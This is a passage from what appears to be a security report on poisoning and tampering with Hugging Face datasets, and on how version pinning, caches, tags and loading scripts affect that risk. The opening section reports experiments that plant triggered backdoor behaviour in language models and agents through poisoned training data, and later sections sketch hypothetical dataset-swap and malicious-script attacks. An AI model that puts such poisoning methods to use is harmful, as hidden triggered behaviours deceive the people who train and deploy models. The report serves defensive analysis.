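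With 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens (pieces of words), the finished agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, the rate in a comparable run was 20%. Using a type of file path that could occur naturally as the trigger raised the rate to 92.7%, but the researchers didn't test that trigger with fewer documents. Larger models were more vulnerable, though the largest had only 4 billion parameters.

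So a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour during pretraining, but ten times as many had only a slight effect on a finished agent when the behaviour was complicated and the trigger rare. A hub attacker also can't know how many bad rows will survive, because pretraining teams combine many sources and filter out duplicates and poor text. There is much less uncertainty when someone fine-tunes on a single hub dataset, and the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues and the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues are better guides to that case.

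### An invented example

Suppose that a dataset has 100,000 pairs of questions and answers, and that people load it 3,000 times a week, 97% of the time without specifying a commit hash. An attacker who has stolen the owner's token replaces 250 answers on Monday morning and restores the originals on Thursday morning. All these numbers are invented.

If the loads are spread evenly over the week, the number that return bad rows is:

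3,000 × 3/7 × 0.97 ≈ 1,247

The other 39 or so loads during those three days request a fixed commit and get the original answers. If the thief had restored the data after one day, about 416 loads would have returned bad rows.

The number of poisoned models could be lower or higher than the 1,247 loads. One user's automated tests might account for hundreds of loads, and many people download a dataset just to look at it. But a single download can supply several training runs or become part of another dataset.

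The bad rows make up 250 of 100,000, or 0.25%. A user who read 100 rows at random would have about a 22% chance of seeing a bad one, and might not recognise it. Comparing the file with last week's version would reveal all 250. Whether 250 rows would affect a model depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. That number was enough to make models produce gibberish in the pretraining experiments, but far too small to teach the hidden action in *SilentCall*.

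### Has anyone done this?

There seems to be no confirmed case of an attacker swapping the data in an established hub dataset. After intruders broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

Carlini and colleagues also found no sign of the older form of the attack when they searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images. In CC-3M, the only match belonged to a domain reseller who answered every request with an advertisement. LAION-400M was harder to check because around 180 million of its images had changed in some way. The researchers sampled a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious.

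This is only weak evidence that no swap has happened, since a brief swap might leave few traces and hardly anyone compares versions. But attackers may also have little reason to swap the data. Poisoned data is useful to them only if someone trains a model on it and deploys that model, and the model then receives the trigger, whereas malware can steal passwords within minutes.

The known abuse of the Hub fits this explanation. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model release reached the list of trending repositories and showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. It contained a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows computers (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026). *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports another campaign that led visitors to malware.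 Both relied on new pages that looked attractive or familiar, and neither swapped an established dataset.

In *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* (2026), the blogger theguptalog claims to have poisoned a hub dataset without anyone noticing. The post describes uploading 1,050 samples of Python code in October 2025, 50 of which contained a planted security flaw, with a description that imitated a popular dataset's. By the blogger's account, people downloaded the dataset 2,400 times in six months. The blogger also says that Hugging Face removed it within 48 hours of a report in April 2026 but had no way to warn those who had downloaded it.

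Nobody appears to have confirmed this story. The dataset's page is gone, and the post's picture of it is an AI-generated mock-up. The post says `load_dataset` runs code by default, which was no longer true by then. It doesn't name any model that learned the flaw. Even if the account is accurate, it describes data that was bad from the first upload, so an early reviewer could have found the problem. A random sample of ten rows would have had about a 39% chance of including at least one of the 50 bad rows.

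## Do the people who train on hosted datasets pin a version?

A swapped dataset reaches only the users who load it through a mutable reference, so the damage depends on how many users pin a version. Very few seem to do so in public code. However, the largest count combines datasets with models, and there seems to be no published figure for datasets alone.

### The Silent Injection audit

In *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel looked at the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub. Hinds founded the security company Red Dot Rocket, and Kammel is an independent security researcher. Of the 50,000 repositories, 1,668 used Hugging Face's libraries. They used a program to search the source code of those 1,668, without running the code, for calls that load something from the Hub.

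They count a call as safe only if it requests a commit hash. A call is unsafe if it gives no revision or names a branch such as `main` or a tag such as `v1.0.0`. Counting tags as unsafe is strict but correct, since owners can move them. Their examples include calls that load models, datasets, single files and tokenizers (which split text into the pieces a model reads).

| Class | Repositories | Share |
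|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,618 | 97.0% |
| Partially safe | 48 | 2.9% |
| Safe | 2 | 0.1% |

According to the audit's headline, 99% of the repositories have the problem. That figure presumably includes the partially safe class, since the unsafe class makes up only 97%. Together the two classes come to 1,666 repositories, or 99.9%.

Hinds and Kammel don't define "partially safe", but it presumably means that a repository pins some of its calls and not others. If so, only 50 of the 1,668 repositories contained any pinned call. Occasional oversights therefore explain few of the cases, because a repository that pinned most of its calls and missed one would be classed as partially safe. Such oversights are possible in projects of this size, since the researchers counted 15,320 affected files, about nine per repository.

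### From repositories to training runs

In the previous section's invented attack, 97% of loads specified no commit hash. The audit's 97% is the share of repositories that specify none, which can differ widely from the share of loads. Suppose that 97 small projects each load a dataset once a week without a hash, and three large projects each load it 100 times a week with one. Then 97% of the projects don't pin, but 300 of the 397 weekly loads, or 76%, return a fixed version. If only the three large projects omitted the hash, 3% of the projects wouldn't pin, but 76% of the loads would be unpinned.

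Many of the 15,320 files may also have little to do with training. Public repositories contain tests, tutorials and demonstrations, and someone who loads a dataset only to look at it has little need to pin it. Some training programs don't contain a dataset's name, because the user types it in when starting a run. The audit covers only public code, so it provides no evidence about what companies do in private.

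Hinds and Kammel also group datasets with models and tokenizers, so a team that pinned all its training data but loaded one tokenizer by name alone would not qualify as safe. Their scanning code is public, so it should be possible to count `load_dataset` calls separately, but their results don't include that count.

A scanner can also miss a pin that is there. MTEB, the benchmark for text embeddings, loads its datasets with this line:

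```python
self.dataset = load_dataset(**self.metadata.dataset)
```

The line contains no revision, but the two asterisks make Python fill in the settings from a list elsewhere in the code, and that list includes a commit hash. A scanner that checked only the call would wrongly report it as unpinned. Hinds and Kammel don't give an error rate, so it's hard to know how often this happened. Such errors would have to be very common to change the overall result.

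### Studies of models and APIs

Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured something similar for models in *Software Dependencies 2.0*. They studied 401 GitHub projects that rely on ready-made models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, another model-sharing site. Only 47 of the projects (12%) specified a version of a model. All 47 did so in the code, and the researchers found no model versions in any project's configuration files or documentation.

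This figure is higher than the audit's 3%, probably in part because the test was easier to pass. Yasmin and colleagues accepted version tags and checked only whether the code filled in the version setting, so a project that wrote `revision="main"` would apparently have counted. The 12% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many of these projects pinned a model in the strict sense.

In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) examined 200 open-source programs that use language models. They defined five "code smells", habits that make software worse without being outright bugs, and one of these is "no model version pinning". In their example from OpenAI's API, which programs use to send requests to its models, the name `gpt-4o` can refer to a newer model whenever OpenAI updates it, whereas `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` always refers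 to the same one. They found this smell in 72 of the 200 programs (36%) and confirmed 22 of the 23 cases they checked by hand.

The other 64% did not necessarily pin their models. Some programs may read the model's name from a settings file, and the researchers didn't measure how many cases their tool missed. They did measure this in a larger follow-up, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), where people labeled a sample of files and the researchers compared the labels with the tool's output. For missing version pins, the tool found 84 of 98 real cases and raised 13 false alarms. Most of its errors, across all the smells they tested, came from values that passed through variables, wrappers or other files. A scanner could miss MTEB's pins for the same reason.

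| Study | What it covers | What counts as a fixed version | Projects that lack one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinds and Kammel | models, tokenizers, datasets and single files, in 1,668 repositories | a commit hash | 97%, plus 2.9% "partially safe" |
| Yasmin and colleagues | models only, in 401 projects | any stated version, including a tag | 88% |
| Mahmoudi and colleagues | models only, mostly through APIs, in 200 programs | a dated name or other fixed identifier | 36% |

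The much lower figure for APIs may reflect how easy pinning is there. A company that sells access to a model can list a dated name beside the short one, and the developer only has to choose the dated one. To pin a hub dataset, a user has to open the repository's history and copy a 40-character hash. If so, the results for hub models are a better guide to datasets than the results for APIs, but applying them to datasets is still a guess.

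### How MTEB pins its datasets

Some projects do pin their data, and MTEB is among the most thorough. It didn't start out that way. An early GitHub issue, reproduced in Lightrun's *Add revision to datasets*, proposed adding a commit hash to the description of each test and passing it to `load_dataset`. The maintainers now do this for every dataset. MTEB's *Adding a Dataset*, a guide for contributors, has a template in which the hash stands directly below the dataset's name:

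```python
dataset={
    "path": "mteb/poem_sentiment",
    "revision": "9fdc57b89ccc09a8d9256f376112d626878e51a7",
}
```

Contributors must fill in every field before the maintainers will include a dataset. The real examples in the guide also load copies from MTEB's own account on the Hub, so the maintainers don't depend on the original owners to keep the data available.

Pinning hasn't stopped the maintainers from fixing mistakes. The poem dataset had duplicates, and some of its test examples also appeared in the training data. The maintainers corrected this, published the test as `PoemSentimentClassification.v2` and recorded which older test it came from. Anyone comparing an old score with a new one can therefore see that they belong to different versions of the test.

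Each result also records the versions of MTEB, the dataset and the model, according to Chung and colleagues. *MVEB* (2026), which introduces a related benchmark for video, adds that MTEB now saves the full settings of a run with its results.

### How JudgeArena came to pin its datasets

Developers can care about reproducibility and still overlook their data. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for benchmarks in which one AI model judges the answers of others, criticises other benchmarks for relying on commercial models that can change without notice. For months, most of the tool's own datasets could also have changed without notice.

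On 29 April 2026, the GitHub contributor alexrs-cohere (2026) pointed out in *Pin dataset revisions for reproducibility* that JudgeArena downloaded data at seven places in its code but pinned a version at only one, for ComparIA, a collection of users' votes on chatbot answers. The other six followed `main`, so any edit by a dataset's owner could change the results. The contributor wrote that this contradicted the paper's claims of reproducibility.

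The contributor's first draft gathered all the datasets into one list but left most of the hashes blank, and a reviewer asked for the current commits to be added. The contributor asked which commits the team had used in its earlier experiments, and meanwhile filled in the latest hash of each repository. The reviewer didn't name any earlier commits, but explained that the team had pinned ComparIA because it "was changing all the time", while the other datasets were static as far as the reviewer knew. The team merged the change on 16 June.

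If the reviewer was right that nobody had edited the other datasets, the new hashes also identify the data used in the earlier experiments. Otherwise, JudgeArena has pinned a later version than the one those experiments used. Readers could probably check this in the repositories' commit histories, unless an owner has squashed them.

JudgeArena also saves a file of details about each run. The paper says this file includes the command, the settings, the software versions, a hash of the judge's instructions and the commit hash of JudgeArena's own code, but doesn't mention a commit hash for the dataset. The entry `"datasets": "4.5.0"` in the paper's example is the version of Hugging Face's `datasets` library, not of the dataset. Another entry is a hash of the question numbers, which confirms that two runs used the same selection of questions. It wouldn't reveal a change in a question's wording,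 because the number would stay the same.

Lushtaku and colleagues write that these details are enough to reconstruct any evaluation fully. That claim is stronger for runs after June, because JudgeArena's code now includes the list of dataset hashes, so anyone who knows the code's commit can look up the data as well. The paper's example, however, comes from a run on 27 February 2026 with the AlpacaEval questions, which JudgeArena was then loading from one of the unpinned repositories. The contributor planned a further change that would write the dataset hashes into each run's file.

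MTEB and JudgeArena both test models, and a benchmark is of little use if its questions change between one model and the next. People who train models have less need for fixed data, since a training run can succeed on data that differ slightly from last month's. These two projects are therefore probably better at pinning versions than typical training code is.

### Why so few people pin

Nobody seems to have surveyed users about this, but the code and the discussions around it suggest several reasons.

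The simplest reason people don't pin is that the shortest call works without any warning that the data may change. Hugging Face's own sample code also requests `main`, and people copy the code they find. Mahmoudi and colleagues counted 2,472 unpinned model names in 72 programs, an average of about 34 each, and suggest that once a project uses an unpinned name, developers repeat it throughout the code. Copying a good template can instead encourage pinning. MTEB's example has a field for the hash, which anyone who copies it must fill in.

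Some tools have made pinning difficult or impossible. Distilabel, Argilla's tool for generating and labelling training data, has a component that loads datasets from the Hub. This component originally had no setting for the revision, so users who wanted a particular commit had to load the data some other way. The developers added the setting later, as CodSpeed's *Add `revision` runtime parameter to `LoadDataFromHub`* records.

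Many people also assume that a dataset is finished. JudgeArena's team pinned the one dataset it knew to be changing and did not pin the ones it thought were static. This is a reasonable way to keep results comparable, because a dataset that never changes gives the same rows whether or not it is pinned. But it is a poor defence against an attacker, whose best target would be an established dataset that nobody expects to change.

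Others want the changes. If the owner of `acme/reviews` corrects 50 wrong labels, someone who trains a new model next month would normally prefer the corrected version, and with `main` they get it automatically. With a pin, somebody has to notice the correction and update the hash. MTEB has maintainers who do this, but most projects probably don't. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 projects that use ready-made models and compared each release with the next. The projects had added, removed or replaced a model in only 406 of 2,814 cases, or 14%, and they changed their software libraries about three times as often. If developers treat datasets the same way, a hash entered today could stay in the code for years, and the project would miss every correction. An unpinned name could stay there just as long, and the data behind it could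 change during that time.

Developers are used to pinning software libraries, but tools automate most of that process. A Python project usually lists its libraries in one file, and a package manager can write a second file, a lockfile, with the exact version of each. These files don't cover datasets or models. In the study by Yasmin and colleagues, 59% of the projects mentioned their models only in the source code, so someone would have to search the code just to find out which models a project uses. JudgeArena's contributor had to create a central list and change the code wherever it downloaded data. The pull request stayed open for almost seven weeks, largely because it conflicted with other work on the same files.

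A user who didn't pin may have no record of what they trained on. The commit hash in the cache isn't automatically saved with the trained model or its documentation, and it's lost when someone clears the cache or shuts down a rented machine. The Hub's suggested format for model cards, the pages that document models, has a place for the revision of an evaluation dataset but not of a training dataset. Someone who later wants to know which version of `acme/reviews` went into a model may have only the date of the training run. They can look for the commit that `main` probably pointed to that day, if the owner has kept the history.

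## What does pinning a commit hash guarantee, and what does it not cover?

A user who requests `acme/reviews` at commit `5e92bd3` gets the files that were in the repository when the owner saved that commit, or an error if the Hub can no longer supply them. The owner can't replace those files without changing the commit hash, because it depends, through a chain of hashes, on the contents of every file. To make the old commit return row 412 as "positive", the owner would need an altered file with the same hash as the original, and nobody knows a practical way to make one.

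Pinning a commit hash fixes the contents of every file in the commit, including the settings in the dataset card and any code. Someone who pinned a good version is therefore safe if the data is later altered or an attacker adds hostile code. But the guarantee doesn't extend to the rows people train on. To produce those rows, software has to find the files, read them and sometimes fetch other material, and most of the gaps in the guarantee come from these steps.

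### What the software verifies

`load_dataset` requests each file from the Hub at the chosen commit and relies on Hugging Face's servers to send the right one. It doesn't recompute the chain of hashes. For ordinary web downloads, the `huggingface_hub` library compares the file's length with the length the Hub reported. This detects an interrupted download but not an edit that leaves the length unchanged.

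The SHA-256 check in `load_dataset` is off by default. It needs expected values to compare with the downloaded files, and it doesn't check the links between those files and the commit hash. When a check fails, Hugging Face suggests that users open a discussion or pull request on the dataset's page to get its integrity checks updated. An owner who changes the data can therefore change the expected values too.

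Pinning protects a user from later changes by the dataset's owner, or by a thief with the owner's token, as long as Hugging Face's systems work properly. An intruder who controlled those systems could send different files for a correct hash. To rule this out, a user can clone the repository with Git, which recomputes the hashes of what it receives, and compare each large file with the checksum in its pointer.

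### Weaknesses in the hash function

Git's 40-character hashes come from SHA-1, a function that cryptographers no longer consider secure. In 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Finding such a pair, called a collision, took them about 2⁶³ computations, compared with about 2⁸⁰ for a secure hash function of the same length.

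A collision is of limited use to an attacker, because the attacker has to prepare both files together. Someone who takes over an established dataset would have to create a new file that matches the hash of an existing one. That should take about 2¹⁶⁰ computations, and no known attack on SHA-1 makes it feasible.

An owner planning a swap from the start could prepare two files with the same SHA-1 hash, publish the harmless one, and later delete the repository and upload the other under the same name. This would be difficult, and much harder than stealing a token and waiting for unpinned users. Since 2017, Git has used a version of SHA-1 that detects the known attacks. For large files, the pointer contains a SHA-256 checksum, and nobody has found a collision for SHA-256, so the attacker would have to create the collision in a pointer, a directory listing or a commit, and hide the random-looking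 bytes that the known attacks need.

### Tags that move

Hugging Face lets users request a particular version of a dataset by commit hash or tag, but only the hash is guaranteed to keep pointing to the same version. Owners can move tags, and how often they do so is hard to measure because a repository normally keeps no record of where a tag used to point.

Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2026), in *Mutating the "Immutable"*, solved this problem with Software Heritage, an archive that repeatedly saves the state of public code repositories. Of the 328.4 million repositories that the archive had saved at least twice, they kept the 45.5 million that used Git and had at least one tag. They compared each saved state of a repository with the next, from February 2016 to October 2025, and found 10,171,046 changes to existing tags.

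| What happened to the tag | Number | What someone who requests the tag gets |
|---|---|---|
| It disappeared | 9,545,038 | an error |
| It moved to a commit with different files | 426,595 | different files |
| It moved to a commit with the same files | 188,974 | the same files |
| It changed type, or vanished and returned, with the same commit | 10,439 | the same files |

Only about 4% of the changes gave users different files under the old tag, but these are the dangerous ones because they cause no error. The changes affected 188,713 repositories, or 0.41% of those with tags, and half of these repositories had three changes or fewer. JetBrains' `intellij-community` and 28 copies of it account for 742,919 deletions, because JetBrains removed tens of thousands of tags that were slowing Git down.

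Among GitHub repositories with more than 500 stars, 0.75% had at least one changed tag, compared with 0.02% of those with at most one star. Part of this difference is probably an artefact, since popular repositories are more likely to have tags and the archive visits them more often. All the counts are lower bounds, because the archive misses a tag that changes and then changes back between two visits.

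The study also recorded an attack. On 14 March 2025, 346 tags in a copy of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a tool that many projects run in their automated tests, moved to a single malicious commit. Its code wrote passwords and other secrets into the projects' logs. At least 340 of the tags had not moved for at least 148 days, so developers had good reason to treat them as fixed. A project that requested a tag such as `v39` ran the attacker's code in its next test, but a project that requested an earlier commit by its hash was safe.

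Recording a hash beside the tag also prevents a silent change. Nixpkgs, a large collection of Linux software packages, does this for source code. Rapaport and colleagues found 32 Nixpkgs packages that referred to an altered tag. With the project's stored copies switched off, seven of them failed to build. Four failed because the tag was gone, and three because the downloaded files no longer matched the recorded hash, which kept the changed code out of the build.

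All of this evidence comes from software repositories. Dataset owners may move tags more or less often than software developers do, and if they are like model developers on the Hub, very few create tags.

### Another version from the cache

Code that specifies the correct hash may still load a different version of a dataset. In January 2026, a user reported in Hugging Face's GitHub issue 7928 that `load_dataset` ignored the requested revision when it couldn't find the dataset on the Hub, and instead loaded the latest version cached on the user's disk, if there was one.

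According to a later proposal to fix this, number 8156 in Hugging Face's *github issues*, the same thing happens when the user is offline or the Hub is unreachable. The library then falls back on the cache and returns the version with the most recent modification time.

Suppose a researcher loads `5e92bd3` on Monday to repeat an old experiment, and `7d1f0a9` on Tuesday to look at the corrected label. On Wednesday the training job runs on a machine without internet access, as is common on shared computing clusters, and requests `5e92bd3`. The library returns `7d1f0a9`, so row 412 is labeled "positive". The researcher's code and notes both give the wrong commit for the finished model.

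The library logs a message that it is using the latest cached version, but it doesn't stop the run. One person who replied to the report thought the message was clear enough to make the problem a missing feature rather than a bug. But a training job can print thousands of lines, and few people read the log of a run that succeeds.

A contributor proposed a fix on 26 April 2026. The issue was still open in July, and Hugging Face's *Datasets Features*, the release notes for version 5.0.0, doesn't list the fix. Version 5.2.0 followed in November, but it's unclear whether it solves the problem. Until a release clearly does, users who work offline can avoid the problem by keeping only one version of the dataset in the cache.

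### Links to other addresses

A commit hash fixes the text of a web address in a data file, but not the content at that address. Pinning an image dataset that lists links therefore does not prevent split-view poisoning unless users also have checksums of the images, as Carlini and colleagues recommended.

A dataset's links can even lead back to its own repository. In the forum thread *Dataset viewer broke after repo rename*, the owner of a vehicle-image dataset describes trying to repair its preview. One attempt used metadata files that gave each image a full web address containing `resolve/main`. Anyone who pinned that version would get fixed labels and boxes, but the images would come from whatever `main` pointed to when they were downloaded. If the owner later replaced an image under the same name, the old labels would be attached to the new image.

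The owner's Parquet files instead used relative paths, which give an image's location within the repository. A pin covers these images because they belong to the same commit. A user therefore has to check how the rows refer to their images or recordings to know what a pin covers.

Full addresses also appear in users' own code. One Hugging Face example loads part of Wikipedia from Parquet files at a web address that again contains `resolve/main`. To pin the files, the user has to replace `main` in the address with a commit hash, because the `revision` setting doesn't apply to it.

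Since a change in April 2026 (number 8150 in Hugging Face's issue list), the `datasets` library no longer embeds remote files when it prepares a dataset as Parquet. A copy saved this way may contain the addresses of images but not the images themselves.

A user can also keep getting old data after the linked file changes. Hugging Face's library detects changes to a remote file by its modification time or its ETag, a version label that web servers send with files. In July 2026 a contributor to the library pointed out that some servers don't update the ETag reliably, so the cache can return old data. The proposed fix was to compare file sizes too, which would still miss an edit that left the size the same.

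### The Hub's Parquet copy

The Hub automatically makes a Parquet version of many public datasets, mainly so that people can browse and search them on the website. It stores this version under a special reference, `refs/convert/parquet`, with its own commits, so a commit hash from `main` identifies the files the owner uploaded but not the converted ones.

For a dataset that is already in Parquet, the copy mostly links to the original files. Hugging Face's *Dataset viewer documentation* explains that for a dataset over 5 GB in another format, the Hub converts only up to 5 GB and labels the result as partial, for example `partial-train`. The copy can also disappear, as the owner of the vehicle-image dataset found after the rename.

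The `datasets` library can load from this copy instead of the owner's files, apparently when the user hasn't requested a revision. Bug report 8269 in Hugging Face's GitHub issues, from June 2026, shows how the two can differ. The library groups the converted files by configuration (a named part of a dataset, such as one language). If the list has a file for English, then one for French, then another for English, the library keeps only the later of the two English files. The user then gets fewer rows than the owner's repository contains.

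Some people request `revision="refs/convert/parquet"` directly, often to load an old dataset that used to need a loading script. This is a mutable reference that Hugging Face's software can update whenever the dataset changes, so it does not pin the data, although it looks like it does.

### The same files, read differently

Even with identical files, upgrading the library can change what a training program receives. Version 5.0.0 changed how the library shuffles a streamed dataset, so the same seed, the starting number that makes a random shuffle repeatable, can now produce a different order. Hugging Face demonstrates this on a dataset of about 123 million numbered rows in 1,024 pieces. With seed 42, the old version began with rows 6,148,853, 6,149,537 and 6,149,418, all from the same small region, while the new version begins with rows 7,836,668, 9,283,505 and 95,847,927.

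The new order is better mixed, which usually helps training, but a pinned dataset and a fixed seed no longer reproduce an earlier run. If training stops before it has used the whole dataset, the model will also have trained on different examples. Hugging Face marked this as a breaking change and added a setting, `max_buffer_input_shards=1`, that restores the old method.

Some upgrades also change the values themselves. The same release stopped the library from turning missing entries in JSON columns into the word "null". A model trained on such a column before the upgrade could have learned from a word the dataset's owner never wrote.

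Future corrections could have similar effects. In August 2026 a user reported in Hugging Face's issue list that `train[-1%:]`, which requests the last 1% of a split, returned all 30 rows of a 30-row split. When Hugging Face fixes this, the same code with the same commit hash will return fewer rows, possibly none.

Audio is another likely case. A decoder turns a compressed recording into the sound values that a model trains on, and two decoders can produce slightly different values from the same file. Version 4.0.0 of the library switched to a decoder called torchcodec. It is unclear how much this matters for a trained speech model, since nobody seems to have published a comparison.

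To repeat a training run, a user therefore needs the library version as well as the commit hash. Pinning both doesn't guarantee that the code will run in ten years, because an old library may eventually stop working with the Hub, as with the frozen Docker image. But while the code still runs, pinning both removes one cause of silent differences.

### When the pinned commit is missing

A pin doesn't stop the owner from deleting the files, and a request for deleted files should fail. For most purposes a failed request is better than receiving different data, but the user still can't repeat the experiment.

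Because of the cache problem, a user whose pinned commit has been deleted might get another cached version instead of an error. A reply to Hugging Face issue 7928 mentions a separate proposal that deals only with invalid revisions, which presumably include deleted commits.

Files can also become unavailable even if the owner does nothing. In November 2025 a user found that some files in `epfml/FineWeb-HQ`, a filtered collection of web text, wouldn't load. Hugging Face traced this to an error made when it moved the repository from Git LFS to its new storage system, and repaired it.

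### The costs of pinning, and the case for `main`

Pinning preserves the chosen version of a dataset, including its mistakes. In December 2025 a user reported that Word documents in `openai/gdpval`, OpenAI's test of professional work tasks, were damaged and caused an "unreadable content" error in Microsoft Word. Someone who had pinned that version would keep getting the damaged documents after any repair, until they changed the hash.

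A pin can also prolong the effects of an attack. In the hypothetical swap described earlier, the thief altered 250 answers on Monday and restored them on Thursday. A user who first loaded the dataset on Tuesday and pinned the newest hash would keep the bad answers in every later run, while a user who followed `main` would get the original answers again from Thursday. Pinning helps only if the chosen version is sound, so a careful user would check the data, or at least the recent commits, before copying the hash.

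Removals are a more serious problem. If a dataset owner removes a photograph on request but keeps the old commits, as *MONET* does, anyone with an old hash can keep training on the photograph, probably without knowing about the request.

These drawbacks make a reasonable case for following `main`. Owners regularly correct their data, and nobody has confirmed a case of an attacker swapping a dataset, so the next change to a typical dataset is far more likely to be an improvement than an attack. Someone who retrains a spam filter every month, tests each new filter and doesn't need to compare it closely with the last one may well be better off with the current data.

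The weakness of this argument is that a user who follows `main` receives both corrections and attacks without notice. A test of general quality may not reveal a backdoor, and after a bad result the user may not know which data caused it. The argument also doesn't apply to benchmarks, which need their questions to stay the same.

For a single training run, pinning hardly conflicts with using the latest data. The newest commit hash returns the same files as `main` at that moment, and it also gives the user a record of what went into the model. From the second run on, someone has to decide whether to update the hash. Comparing the two versions first takes work, but it would let the user get the owner's corrections without accepting every change unseen.

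The table compares the three ways of requesting a version.

| Threat | `main` | Tag | Commit hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the data later | exposed | exposed if the tag moves | protected |
| Someone adds hostile code later | exposed | exposed if the tag moves | protected |
| The data or code was already bad | exposed until the owner fixes it | exposed unless the owner moves the tag | exposed until the user changes the hash |
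| The user misses corrections and removals | no | yes, unless the owner moves the tag | yes |
| The owner deletes old versions | unaffected | error if the tagged commit is gone | error if the commit is gone |
| The library loads another cached version when offline | possible | possible | possible |
| Content at outside addresses changes | exposed | exposed | exposed |
| The library loads the Hub's Parquet copy | possible | apparently not | apparently not |
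| A library upgrade changes the rows or their order | exposed | exposed | exposed |

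## Why could loading a dataset run code, and why did Hugging Face end this?

Until July 2025, a dataset repository could contain a loading script as well as data. The script was a Python file that built the dataset, and Hugging Face's `datasets` library would run it on the computer of whoever loaded the dataset. It had the same name as its repository, so `my_dataset` would contain `my_dataset.py`.

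Owners needed scripts mainly for files that the library couldn't read by itself. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* recommends them for unsupported formats and complicated preparation, and says that data in a common format such as CSV or Parquet probably doesn't need one. A script could also download data from any website, so the owner didn't have to upload it to the Hub. The guide's main example is a script for SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The script downloads two JSON files from SQuAD's own website, which group questions by paragraph and paragraphs by article, and turns them into a table with one row per question.

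In the forum thread *How to tweak a dataset without a loading script?*, a user remarked, without giving a count, that most datasets with scripts didn't keep their data on Hugging Face. Sometimes a licence ruled out even an automatic download. Hugging Face's *Load* says that users of the MATINF dataset had to fill in a form to get a link, download the files themselves and tell the library where the files were.

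The library grew out of TensorFlow Datasets, which includes its scripts in the software itself. Hugging Face's library instead downloads a script only when someone requests the dataset, which its README lists as one of the main differences between the two. Anyone could therefore publish a dataset without waiting for a new version of the library, but people could also run scripts that none of the library's maintainers had seen.

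### Running a loading script, step by step

Suppose that `acme` has a second repository, `acme/archive`, for older film reviews. The reviews are in a text file on the company's website, and each line has a label, two colons and the review. The repository's script, `archive.py`, could look like this:

```python
import datasets

class Archive(datasets.GeneratorBasedBuilder):
    def _info(self):
        return datasets.DatasetInfo(features=datasets.Features({
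            "text": datasets.Value("string"),
            "label": datasets.Value("string"),
        }))

    def _split_generators(self, dl_manager):
        path = dl_manager.download("https://example.org/reviews.txt")
        return [datasets.SplitGenerator(
            name=datasets.Split.TRAIN, gen_kwargs={"filepath": path})]

    def _generate_examples(self, filepath):
        with open(filepath) as f:
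            for i, line in enumerate(f):
                label, text = line.rstrip("\n").split("::", 1)
                yield i, {"text": text, "label": label}
```

When someone called `load_dataset("acme/archive")` in an old version of the library, the following happened:

1. The library resolved the name to the newest commit on `main`, as it does for any dataset.
2. It found `archive.py`, downloaded it and imported it. Importing a Python file runs every statement at its top level, so hostile code could act at this point, before the library had fetched any data.
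3. The library created an object from the class `Archive`. Python then runs the class's `__init__` method, if the script defines one, which gave an attacker another early opportunity.
4. `_info` gave the library the names and types of the columns.
5. `_split_generators` downloaded the text file and assigned it to the training split.
6. `_generate_examples` read the file and returned one row at a time, and the library wrote the rows to an Arrow table in the cache.

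The script ran inside the user's Python program, with all the user's permissions. On a shared computing cluster, those permissions might include access to colleagues' data.

A script could also poison the data. One more line in `_generate_examples` could make `archive.py` change the label to "positive" on every review that mentions a certain studio. The text file on the website would stay the same, so comparing it with an older copy wouldn't show the change. The user would have to read the script or compare the finished rows to find it.

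### Trusting every later version

In later versions of the library, a user had to allow the script explicitly:

```python
ds = load_dataset("acme/archive", trust_remote_code=True)
```

The setting is a yes or no, so permission given after reading one version of the script also covers any version that later replaces it. Suppose that someone reads `archive.py` on Monday, finds it harmless and adds the setting to a training program that runs every night. On Friday, a thief with the owner's token adds a few lines that copy the user's passwords to another server. The program requests `main`, so that night it downloads the new script and runs it without prompting the user.

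The same thing can happen if the repository gets a new owner. Zhao and colleagues mention "AI Jacking", a technique described by the company Legit Security, in which an attacker registers an abandoned dataset name that used to belong to a respected organisation. Programs that still request that name then fetch the attacker's repository.

Adding a commit hash solves both problems:

```python
ds = load_dataset(
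    "acme/archive",
    revision="b82f6d1e04c97a35e8d1f06b7c2a94e35d70f18c",
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
```

When a user pins a commit, the library runs only the script in that commit. If a stranger has taken over the repository's name, the request should fail because the new repository doesn't contain the commit. Hugging Face knew that reading a script wasn't enough. The library's README asked users to pin the revision as well as check scripts before running them, but the audit of public code suggests that few people pinned it.

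A pin didn't cover the files that a script downloaded from other websites, but early versions of the library offered some protection. According to Hugging Face's documentation for version 2.6.0, `load_dataset` checked the size and SHA-256 checksum of each downloaded file, and a mismatch probably meant that the original host had changed the file. By the last versions that could run scripts, Hugging Face had turned the checksum comparison off by default.

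Hugging Face's maintainers reviewed the script of every dataset that people contributed through the library's GitHub repository. Users could recognise these datasets by their one-word names, such as `squad` or `glue`. Datasets with an account name in front had no such review. The last documentation to cover scripts still describes this rule, but its examples of one-word names have become `rajpurkar/squad` and `nyu-mll/glue`, which also start with an account name. By then users could no longer tell from the name whether anyone at Hugging Face had read the script.

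### Abuse of the dataset viewer

Hugging Face's servers also ran loading scripts. The Hub's viewer displays a dataset's rows on its web page, and if the dataset had a loading script, the servers had to run it to get the rows. Anyone with an account could therefore upload a program and have Hugging Face run it.

Hugging Face switched the viewer off for these datasets. Its staff said in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* that "some people were abusing it" and advised owners to remove their scripts and upload the data in a supported format. The staff didn't say what the abusers did. They might have attacked the servers or just used them for free computing.

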